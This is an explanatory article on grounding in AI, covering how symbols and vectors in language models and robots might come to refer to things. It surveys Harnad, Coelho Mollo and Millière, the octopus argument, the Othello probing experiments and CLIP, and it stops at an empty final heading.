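# Grounding in AI systems: how learned concepts are tied to the physical world and to what people mean

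## What grounding means

In artificial intelligence, grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and affects what the system does, such as a symbol in a program or a pattern of activity in a neural network. Grounding interests philosophers because it bears on the old question of how anything can have meaning, and engineers because a machine working in a kitchen, for example, has to act on the right objects and follow instructions that people give in words.

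Someone tells a household robot to "put the mug in the sink", and there is a mug on the kitchen table. What must be true for the robot's "mug" to refer to that mug?

Suppose a robot is told to put the mug in the sink. For the word "mug" to be grounded, some state inside the robot has to change when the mug moves or disappears, and that state has to steer the arm. The word has to affect the movement too, so that "put the bowl in the sink" sends the arm somewhere else. A suitable answer doesn't establish grounding, since a tape recorder can play "I'm putting the mug in the sink" to an empty room. A single suitable movement doesn't either, since an arm that always swings through the same arc may clear the table today and miss the mug tomorrow, when it stands ten centimetres further left. The robot must also be able to mistake something else for a mug. If it drops a small flowerpot in the sink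 because the flowerpot has a handle, that should count as a mistake about mugs, which it can only be if the state was about mugs to begin with.

### Harnad's problem and his solution

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the question its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about symbol systems, which are programs that combine discrete tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shape. If the robot's program contains the lines MUG IS-A CONTAINER and CONTAINER HOLDS LIQUID, it can derive that mugs hold liquid. The program would work the same way if X17 replaced MUG throughout. People can read the tokens as being about mugs, but Harnad called such meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in those people's heads. He asked how meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system.

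Harnad's illustration is a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, which explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone would follow each string of characters to another string without finding out what any of them means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult. People who decipher dead languages and secret codes manage something close to it because they can guess from a first language and their experience of the world. He thinks learning Chinese as a *first* language from the same book would be impossible, and this is closer to the position of a program that has only symbols. On this reasoning, adding every novel and newspaper in Chinese would not help, because they would only give the learner more symbols.

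The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is a closely related thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding any of them. Searle concluded from the man's lack of conscious understanding that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad counts the Room as an example of the symbol grounding problem, but he went on to ask what must be added to symbols for them to pick out things in the world.

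Harnad thought that the philosopher Jerry Fodor's suggestion to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way" left nearly all of the problem unexplained. For the robot, this might mean fitting a camera and wiring it to MUG. But the robot would still have to tell mugs from jugs and everything else, even when a mug stood in shadow, half behind a kettle, or with its handle turned away. How it does that is most of what a theory of the mind was supposed to explain.

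So Harnad's own proposal starts from the senses and works up. It separates discrimination, which is telling two inputs apart and judging how alike they are, from identification, which is giving the same name to every member of a category. For discrimination, Harnad proposed iconic representations, which are analog copies of the pattern that an object casts on a sense organ. A system can compare two inputs by laying one icon over the other and measuring the mismatch. Icons don't work for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, as mugs do into cups and cups into bowls. Identification needs categorical representations, which are icons filtered to keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things one might confuse them with. For mugs, these might include a handle and a flat base. Evolution may have supplied a few such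 filters, but the system must learn most of them.

Once names attach to categorical representations, combining them can ground new names. In Harnad's example, someone who can identify horses and stripes by sight, and who then learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. "Zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes". Similarly, a robot with working categories for "mug" and "lid" could find a travel mug from the description "a mug with a lid".

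This makes grounding much easier than it first looks, since only an elementary stock of words needs direct contact with the senses. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, a post that treats grounding as a practical problem, gives the example of a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia holds far more information than the short text but is nearly useless without it. A reader with both can make sense of the whole encyclopaedia. But that reader already knows English, so this is Harnad's difficult case, not his impossible one. The example shows that a small link to a known language can unlock a large body of text, but it doesn't explain how a first language becomes grounded.

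Harnad suggested using a neural network to make the first link. A network that receives icons and feedback about their names can adjust itself until it responds to the features that determine which name applies. He sketched this design but did not report a working system. He also proposed a test for such a system. It should meet the formal definition of a symbol system and be able to tell apart, name and describe everything in the world that its symbols stand for. If a system passed, its symbols' meanings would be fixed by what it can do with the objects themselves, regardless of how an onlooker interprets its output.

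### Why the problem returns for vectors

Robots and chatbots now rely heavily on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, or weights, that training tunes on data. Their use has not solved the grounding problem, even though Harnad gave networks a role in solving it. Explaining why requires a few terms.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as camera images to movements of the robot's arm. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that leads to more reward. The reward is a number, which for the robot could be 1 when the mug ends up in the sink and 0 otherwise. In preference training, people judge which of two outputs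 or behaviours is better, and the system learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the token that actually came next. Because the model learns from the contexts in which words occur, words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vector for "mug" will be close to the vector for "cup" and far from the vector for "parliament". Its position reflects how people use the word, so it is not arbitrary in the way that X17 was.

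The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that this seems to make no difference to the original worry. Nearness to "cup" is a relation between one vector and another. The model gets from numbers to numbers by algebra, much as the older program got from symbols to symbols by rules, and no one has yet explained what connects either the numbers or the symbols to a mug. They call this the vector grounding problem: how can vectors that a system manipulates only for their numerical values come to refer to things in the world, without people to interpret them? Harnad's networks avoided the problem because their inputs were sensory patterns from the objects. A language model is built from similar components, but its inputs are tokens. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), fluency by itself settles nothing about meaning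 or reference.

A photocopy of a letter means what the letter meant, but language models produce new sentences, and most of these have no human author who meant something by them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the text a model learns from already has meaning because people have dealt with the world, so models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. On this view, any grounding they have comes from people. That may be right about a chatbot whose output a person reads. It helps less with a robot, which has to use a word to guide its arm to a particular object before any person interprets the word, wherever its meaning comes from.

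### Five things people call grounding

This literature is difficult partly because writers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and hold that only referential grounding bears on the problem they and Harnad address. In their view, the other four link a representation to further representations, and someone still has to explain how those connect to the world.

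**Referential grounding** is the relation by which a representation picks out something in the world. The robot has referential grounding if some state inside it is about the mug on the table. Philosophers of mind have long debated what makes a state about something, and Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on an answer with three parts. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Even a coffee ring on the table carries some information about the mug, so the system must also use the state *because* of the information it carries. In the robot, a pattern of activity that appears when a mug is in view would have to guide the gripper. Finally, it must be possible for the state to be wrong. If the pattern appears for a flowerpot, something must make that a false alarm about mugs rather than a correct report of mugs-or-flowerpots.

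*The Vector Grounding Problem* explains this by the pattern's history. Training kept the pattern because it carried information about mugs and so helped the robot succeed. Carrying that information is therefore the pattern's function, and it can fail to perform it. Similarly, evolution selected neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges, and they misfire when an optical illusion makes people see an edge that is not there. The final version of the paper (2026) gives two conditions for grounding. An internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

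**Sensorimotor grounding** links a concept to a system's own representations of perception and movement. The robot has it if "mug" connects to how mugs look through its camera, how wide the gripper opens for one, and how a full one pulls on the wrist. Coelho Mollo and Millière put Harnad's solution in this category but think it falls short because it leaves open how the sensory representations connect to the mug. An earlier draft of their paper imagines implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would have rich links between "mug" and the sight, weight and sound of mugs. But it would never have interacted with a mug itself and, like a language model, would only have data from people who have.

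This objection seems fair against sensorimotor grounding as they define it, but less fair against Harnad. He explained that his icons and categories connect to objects through a causal chain, which runs from the object to the sense organ and on to the internal changes left by a history of dealing with such objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière require something similar. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopaedia entry with the same title as his earlier paper, Harnad (2003) more explicitly identifies grounding with the capacity to pick out what a symbol refers to and interact with it. They mainly disagree about whether the causal chain has to pass through the system's own senses. Harnad thinks it does, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding, and argue that a model trained only on text can refer.

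**Relational grounding** connects a word to other words, as "mug" is connected to "cup", "handle" and "coffee", or "bachelor" to "unmarried". These relations are not the whole meaning of "mug", though they may be for a few words such as "and", since someone who knows which inferences "and" allows knows what it means. According to the same earlier draft, indefinitely many networks of representations could each be internally consistent, so something besides consistency has to explain how a system came to have one that fits our world.

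**Communicative grounding** is the work two speakers do to establish that they mean the same thing. For example, a robot that sees two mugs on a table might ask, "The blue one?" Or it might call a glass with a handle a mug until its owner corrects it, after which they both use the word the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think such exchanges can solve the vector grounding problem, because the exchanges can only calibrate representations that are already about something. They do think people need communicative grounding, because two speakers can connect the same word to the world in different ways without noticing. These differences could be larger between a person and a machine. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model tracks features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. A robot might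 have a state that is well grounded in *light objects with something to hook a finger through*. That state would work as "mug" until the robot saw a pair of scissors, which also fits the description.

**Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of recorded facts. The robot looks up "mug" in a household inventory and finds that this one is ceramic and dishwasher-safe. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, consulted a base of medical rules in this way. Developers often use "grounding" in this sense when they link a chatbot to a set of documents so that its answers draw on them. Epistemic grounding is useful for accuracy, but it is not the subject here. The inventory's entries are also words, so the question of what ties words to the mug remains.

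### Understanding and consciousness

Writers on the topic often conflate grounding with understanding. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, defines symbol grounding as connecting representations to their real-world referents and acquiring "meaningful understanding". A system might do the first without the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim about whether language models understand anything. In their view, a system with no mind can have a state that is about mugs.

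This separation creates a problem, which Wojciech Kryszak raised in a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. He asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, the kind of feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature, since engineers tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour. The two conditions don't obviously exclude the controller. One could take this as a reason to reject the account, or one could accept that referential grounding is a modest property that quite simple machines may have, and that finding it in a robot tells us little about the robot's intellect. The second reading fits better with how little Coelho Mollo and Millière claim for referential grounding.

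Harnad has a much stricter standard for understanding. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a 2025 exchange with a chatbot, he holds that understanding can come only from the bottom up, in a system that can interact with the things its words refer to as a person could, on any topic and for any length of time. By that standard, language models are tools like dictionaries, and all the grounding is in the user.

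Harnad does not equate even this with consciousness. In the encyclopaedia entry, he treats grounding as necessary for meaning but doubts that it is sufficient. He imagines a robot that lives among people for a lifetime, indistinguishable from them. It would always put the right mug in the sink and use the right words to talk about the washing-up, but it might still not be conscious or mean anything it said. Harnad sees no way to find out whether it did.

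## What text alone can teach a model about the world

Text seems like the least promising source of grounding, because a language model that learns only from text receives many sentences about mugs but has no contact with an actual mug. Any connection it has to mugs must come through the people who wrote those sentences. Until about 2021, whether such a connection is possible was mostly a question for philosophers. Since then, researchers have also looked inside trained models, and some of their findings are relevant to that question.

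### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander while posing as the other.

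The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult she has designed for throwing coconuts and asks for comments, it replies with a vague compliment, which she accepts because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she picks up some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail here because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so it cannot work out what one would do to the other.

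Applied to language models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks, sounds, bytes) and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The text that a language model learns from contains only form.
3. A learner that has only form cannot work out a relation whose other end it never observes.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from text, however much text it gets.

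Bender and Koller use the octopus thought experiment to support premise 3. They accept that some text contains more than form, as they define it. For example, Java programs alone would not teach a learner what the programs do, but unit tests would supply a little of the missing information, because they state the output a program should give for a certain input.

Bender and Koller also used the story to predict that a system trained only on text could not answer the bear question usefully, and this prediction has held up poorly. They printed some useless replies from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but later models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. In their retelling of the story, the islander might never notice the switch. The octopus had also heard only two people chatting, whereas a modern model's training text includes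 many survival manuals. Even if the octopus gave good advice about bears, one could still ask whether the advice was about bears for the octopus too, or only for the islander.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 1 in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They draw on conceptual role theories, in which a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts in the same mind. This idea is plausible for the bishop in chess, which can be a piece of wood or a shape on a screen and is a bishop because of what the rules let it do. It is also plausible for "mortgage", and for "unicorn", which means something although there are no unicorns to refer to. If such relations make up much of meaning, then text records much of meaning, and a model whose internal states are related in the right ways has some of it.

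Conceptual role works less well for words that have to refer to something in the world. On an exact mirror image of Earth, most people would write with the hand on what we would call their left side, and they would call it their right hand. Their libraries would hold the same sentences as ours, so a model trained on their text would end up with the same vectors as a model trained on ours. Their word "right" would refer to the opposite side from ours, but conceptual role can't distinguish the two words because they have the same role.

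Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they give up reference in their title. But a robot needs reference to follow an instruction to turn right. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé raise a different objection. They grant that models implement systematic relations between representations, but deny that this amounts to human meaning, because in people those relations rest on perception, action and the practice of giving reasons.

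### Reference inherited from other speakers

Our books differ from the mirror-Earth books in where they came from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), use this kind of fact to argue against premise 2. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they hold that a model's inputs are always strings with a history of people using them to refer to things, rather than bare strings.

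Koch (2025) holds that proper names and some related terms in a model's text can inherit their reference from earlier speakers, an argument that *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* also reports. The idea comes from the philosophy of names. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that carry his name. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, so what these people believe about Peano is false. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Saul Kripke used this case to argue that reference depends more on such chains than on what the speaker knows. If Kripke is right, a model doesn't need to know what Peano looked like to refer to him.

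Kripke also required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon, likes the sound and gives the name to a pet armadillo has broken the chain. It is hard to say what would count as such an intention in a language model. Without the condition, the word suggestions on a phone keyboard would refer too, so saying that a model's words refer would seem to mean little.

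Inheritance also explains little about what happens inside the model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that reference can pass through text but considers the account incomplete for this reason. For example, a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, but the history of the word "Paris" leads back to both cities, so it does not explain how the model identifies the right one in a given sentence.

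### What training keeps, and why

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account sets two conditions on a model's internal states. A state must carry information about the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information.

In a 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they think text easily meets the first condition, because people who live in the world write it and it carries traces of how the world is arranged. In their example "Veni, vidi, vici", the order of the verbs follows the order of the events. They also use the example of enriched uranium, which most people know only from what others have told them. Their thoughts are still about uranium, so an indirect link can be enough. The two concede that a model depends entirely on such links, whereas a person has direct links to many other things, and they call this difference substantial.

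The second condition is harder to meet. In next-token prediction, a model's success depends only on matching the next token, so a state could survive training because it tracks how people write, regardless of what the world is like. They therefore base their main argument on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model further for accuracy.

The draft illustrates this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that adjusts a model straight from pairs of better and worse answers. Suppose that a model gets the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and produces two answers, Canberra and Sydney. Judges who care only about truth prefer Canberra. Call the preferred answer *a* and the rejected one *b*. Training then reduces the quantity

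$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. *L* falls as Canberra gains probability relative to Sydney. Training on many thousands of such pairs changes the weights so that internal states that help produce true answers gain influence over the output.

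According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, those states persist because they carry information about Australia, or whatever else the question concerned. Success now depends on facts about Australia, and no longer on which city's name appears more often near the country's. The states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information, and when the model answers "Sydney" it is wrong about Australia, as well as choosing a token that its training made unlikely.

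The formula also shows a weakness in the argument. The world enters the formula only through the judges' decision about which answer to call *a*, so if the judges share a false belief, training rewards the false answer. Where the judges are right, one can explain a state's survival equally well by saying that it tracked the truth or that it tracked what people like the judges believe. Philosophers discuss a version of this problem using the frog, whose visual cells respond to flies and to any other small dark thing that moves. In the draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided. That seems too quick in this case, because the two explanations predict different answers to every question that the judges get wrong. Still, the judges' beliefs are also outside the text, so on either explanation the states are about something beyond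 words.

The two conditions explain why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider images and a body neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model trained only on text can meet both conditions, while a model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected for something more. If engineers use a language model to turn spoken requests into commands for a robot's separate controller, the robot's movements do not affect the language model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat newer robot models differently, because the training of those models ties perception, action and success together. Each case depends on the history of selection, and sensors or motors count when they are part of that history.

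### A board inside a move predictor

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Their best evidence comes from board games, and the classic experiment is in *Emergent World Representations* by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023).

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so knowing which moves are legal requires knowing where every disc lies and who owns it. Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as GPT on lists of moves, such as "E3", with no rules and no picture of a board. The lists came from 20 million games that a program generated by picking legal moves at random. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained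 copy. Memory of particular games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, then tested the network on those games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for the board in the network's internal activity using probes, which are much smaller models trained to read a particular fact from that activity. A simple linear probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty about a fifth of the time. Adding one layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7%. The same type of probe had an error of about 26% on an untrained network. This comparison was needed because a powerful enough probe might work out the board from the moves by itself.

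A probe can show that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity partway through a game until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour changed, then let the network continue. If it was using this internal board, its predictions should have switched to the moves that were legal on the altered one, and they did. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it added, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the same altered boards. When they repeated the test with boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game had contained such a board, so the network must have been computing its predictions from the position.

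Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) later found why the linear probes had done badly. The network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour, and a linear probe for the player's and opponent's discs is right about 99% of the time. The researchers could then change the network's play just by adding a vector to its activations.

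This is strong evidence against one reading of premise 3, that training on form teaches a model only shallow statistics about which symbols follow which. It is weaker evidence about reference to the physical world. The random games were never played on a physical board, so the network's states track a structure defined by the rules and don't refer to any physical discs. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no list of sentences determines where the mug is. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem aware of this, and say that the argument from prediction alone is most plausible in formally constrained domains.

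The Othello experiment also leaves open part of the second condition in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026). The paper separates two questions. The first is whether a mechanism contributes to success now, which researchers can test by switching it off. The second is whether training retained the mechanism because of that contribution, which calls for controls on the system's history. The paper's pilot study of pretrained word vectors found evidence of the first but could not certify the second. The Othello interventions have the same limitation. The network very likely acquired its representation of the board because it helps to predict moves, but altering the finished network can't show this. Researchers could train a second network on the same games, with a task for which the position is irrelevant, and check whether a board representation still forms.

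Good predictions don't guarantee a good internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by those directions contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. Closing about 1% of the real streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different positions alike when the same moves were legal in both. Training had kept as much of the board as the task needed, as one would expect from an account based on selection.

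### Colours and places

Researchers have also tested text-only models for structure that comes from the physical world. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour terms inside models such as BERT with the distances between the colours themselves in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances agreed to a significant degree, and agreed better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models were trained only on text, so the structure must have come from how people write about colours.

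In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested what it would take to connect such a structure to something outside ordinary prose. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, a prompt with examples that paired colour words with RGB codes, the numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. Other prompts paired words such as "left" with positions in a small grid made of text characters. The largest version could often apply words that had not appeared in the examples. As a control, they rotated the whole space, so that each word went with a different colour or direction but the relations between them stayed the same. The model did much better on this than on a random assignment of words. So it was using the relations it had learned from text, and a few examples were enough to show how those relations lined up with the colours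 or directions. On mirror Earth, a few examples of "right" would likewise be enough to show which direction the word meant there.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of about 40,000 places around the world to Meta's text-only Llama 2 models. They fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation among places left out of the fitting. It accounted for less than half of the variation among places within New York City, and it did clearly worse on places in a given country when the researchers left that whole country out of the fitting.

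This result is less remarkable than it sounds, because text about places is full of geography and a model that compresses the text will pick some of it up. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from how often their names occur together in newspapers. That supports the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions but has little bearing on the second. Quigley and Maynard class a readout that researchers supply for a test as part of the measuring instrument. By that rule, the map belongs to Gurnee and Tegmark's probe until someone shows that the model relies on it. The Othello researchers showed that their model relies on its representation of the board, but most of the evidence for a world map doesn't show that kind of reliance.

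### Where the ratings of models and people diverge

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested whether text carries the structure of sensory experience beyond colour. They used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in earlier psychology studies. Some ratings came from the Glasgow Norms, in which 829 people had judged words on dimensions such as how pleasant, arousing or concrete they are. The rest came from the Lancaster Norms, in which 3,500 people had judged how strongly they experience a concept through each of several senses and through action with each of several parts of the body. Xu and colleagues put the same kinds of question to language models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured how closely the models' answers matched people's.

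The models matched people best on dimensions that have little to do with the body, less well on sensory dimensions, and worst on motor ones. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on dimensions related to vision. These models were also newer and better in other ways, but a general improvement would presumably have shown up across all dimensions, so the pattern suggests that the images helped.

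Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive result with a different method. They asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of stimuli described in text, across six sensory domains including pitch, taste and colour. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which people arrange musical notes. Training on images did not particularly improve GPT-4's judgements of colour. The two studies are compatible if text records how sensations compare with each other better than it records how much each sense contributes to a concept. For example, people often write that orange is close to red, but rarely write how much of their knowledge of a mug comes from touch.

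Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the sizes of the gaps they found are out of date. Both also measured how closely models' outputs agreed with people's, which is a poor test of either the presence or absence of grounding. A model trained on the Lancaster ratings could reproduce them perfectly without having any internal state connected to a hand. A colour-blind person's answers about colour would differ from the average, but that person could still refer to a mug. Xu and colleagues' result is better evidence about *sensorimotor* grounding. It suggests that text provides little of the knowledge a robot would need to pick up the mug.

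### Whose grounding is it?

Critics of the idea that text can ground a model mostly accept these findings but dispute their significance. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) responds to Coelho Mollo and Millière (the journal issue is dated 2023, though the article cites work from 2026). He argues that the theory of representation they rely on gained its credibility from its application to animals such as frogs and bees. A frog whose cells misfire at shadows goes hungry, so its environment selects against the error. A language model's sentences are instead judged by people, and Cojocariu concludes that the model gets its connection to the world from them.

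By itself, this argument proves too much, because it would also imply that a sniffer dog's response isn't about drugs. A handler trains the dog by rewarding it when it sits beside the right suitcase. The dog has no use for drugs, and human judgement alone determines which responses are rewarded, yet the dog's response is surely about the drugs. Unlike the model, the dog can sense what it is responding to. The argument therefore depends mainly on Cojocariu's second point, which is about causes. The frog's cell is active while the fly is there and stops when the fly has gone. Fire is one of the distant causes of a language model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote the text, but no present fire changes anything in the model. Cojocariu calls the model's link ancestry and the frog's link coupling.

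He illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air. Only new text from the settlers could correct it. This is a real weakness, and a serious one in a robot, but it seems to show that the model is out of date more than that it refers to nothing. Someone who had spent twenty years in a monastery without news would also be wrong about many things, but their words would still refer to those things. Uranium poses the same problem for Cojocariu, since most people can refer to it even though nothing in their heads changes when a piece of it moves.

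The experiments do bear on another of Cojocariu's arguments. He compares the structure inside a model to a picture of a cat, which preserves the cat's shape without referring to any cat, and he thinks the same is true of the Othello board. But the Othello network's predictions change when its board changes, so the network uses that structure, whereas nothing in a picture uses the cat's shape. No result of this kind could satisfy him completely, because he holds that grounding belongs to an organism's experience and that no test conducted in language can detect whether experience is present.

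Floridi and his co-authors also think that a model only borrows its grounding ("inheritance is not possession"), and they extend this claim to images and robots. They discuss a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on material that kept descriptions of a scene separate from what people said in it. When the scene matched, the models gave the right word a higher probability than word co-occurrence would predict. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to middle-layer components that gather and pass on information about the scene, and disabling some of them made the predictions worse. Floridi and his co-authors reply that the scene was itself only a representation, since a model receives pixels or sensor readings rather than the world itself.

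The question of how signals acquire meaning is hard to limit to machines. The brain receives only nerve signals from the eye, and Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks how the electrical potentials and chemicals in our brains acquire meaning. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the world, while machines process data about it. This moves the dispute from reference to consciousness, and finding a representation of a game board inside a network or giving a robot an arm won't settle it.

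Harnad's objection has the advantage that a machine could meet it. In Harnad's *Vector Grounding?* (2023), an exchange on his blog, an anonymous correspondent suggests that models are grounded indirectly, through other people's experience, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replies that indirect grounding, in which words get their meaning from other words as "zebra" does, must start from a set of directly grounded words. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. Blind people can ground such a set through touch, hearing and movement, and they use that experience to make sense of what they hear about colour, whereas a language model has no directly grounded words to start from.

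The Othello result does not answer this objection, because a network that predicts moves cannot recognise or handle a disc. Patel and Pavlick's experiment comes closer to answering it. RGB codes are still symbols, so Harnad would not count them as direct contact, but the experiment suggests that a model trained on text needs fairly few outside examples to fix the meanings of a whole family of words. Text seems to supply much of what Harnad calls indirect grounding, which still depends on a small set of directly grounded words. He says that a language model which was also an autonomous robot, able to learn to recognise and manipulate the things its basic words stand for, would "have a shot at it".

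## How robot models link words to images and movements

The kind of robot Harnad asks for must link the word "mug" to camera images of mugs and to the commands that move its arm. Engineers got the link to images working first.

### Matching pictures with captions

Models learn much of the link between words and images through contrastive learning, which trains them to match captions to pictures. The best-known example is CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. The researchers trained both on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet.

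Training takes a batch of *N* pictures with their captions and measures the similarity *s* of every picture to every caption, including the wrong ones. It then adjusts both networks to reduce

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of a matching pair. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption *i*. The number τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Reducing *L* pulls each picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and pushes it away from those of the other captions.

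Suppose a batch has three captions, about a mug, a bowl and a dog, and the model scores a photograph of a mug at 2, 1 and 0 against them (after dividing by τ). The right caption then has a probability of about 0.67, so the photograph adds 0.41 to the sum. If training raises the first score to 4, the probability rises to 0.94 and the contribution falls to 0.07. The trained model can later be used to name an object by comparing a new photograph with captions such as "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a bowl" and choosing the closest caption.

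This is close to what Harnad wanted his neural network to do, which was to keep the features that distinguish mugs from things they might be confused with. But the loss only rewards separating a caption from the others in the same batch, and most of those are easy to rule out. A batch that contains "a mug on a plate" will rarely contain "a plate on a mug", so a model can do well while making little use of word order. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this argument in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (2023), after finding that several such models were poor at telling correct captions from ones with the same words rearranged. That would be a serious weakness in a robot that has to put one object on top of another.

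CLIP has a causal link to present objects that a text-only model lacks, at least for as long as someone keeps giving it photographs. Cojocariu complained that a fire burning now changes nothing in a language model. If someone takes the mug off the table and photographs the table again, CLIP produces a different vector because the mug is gone. The words still come from people, since CLIP learns which pictures people would describe with "mug".

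### What one child saw and heard

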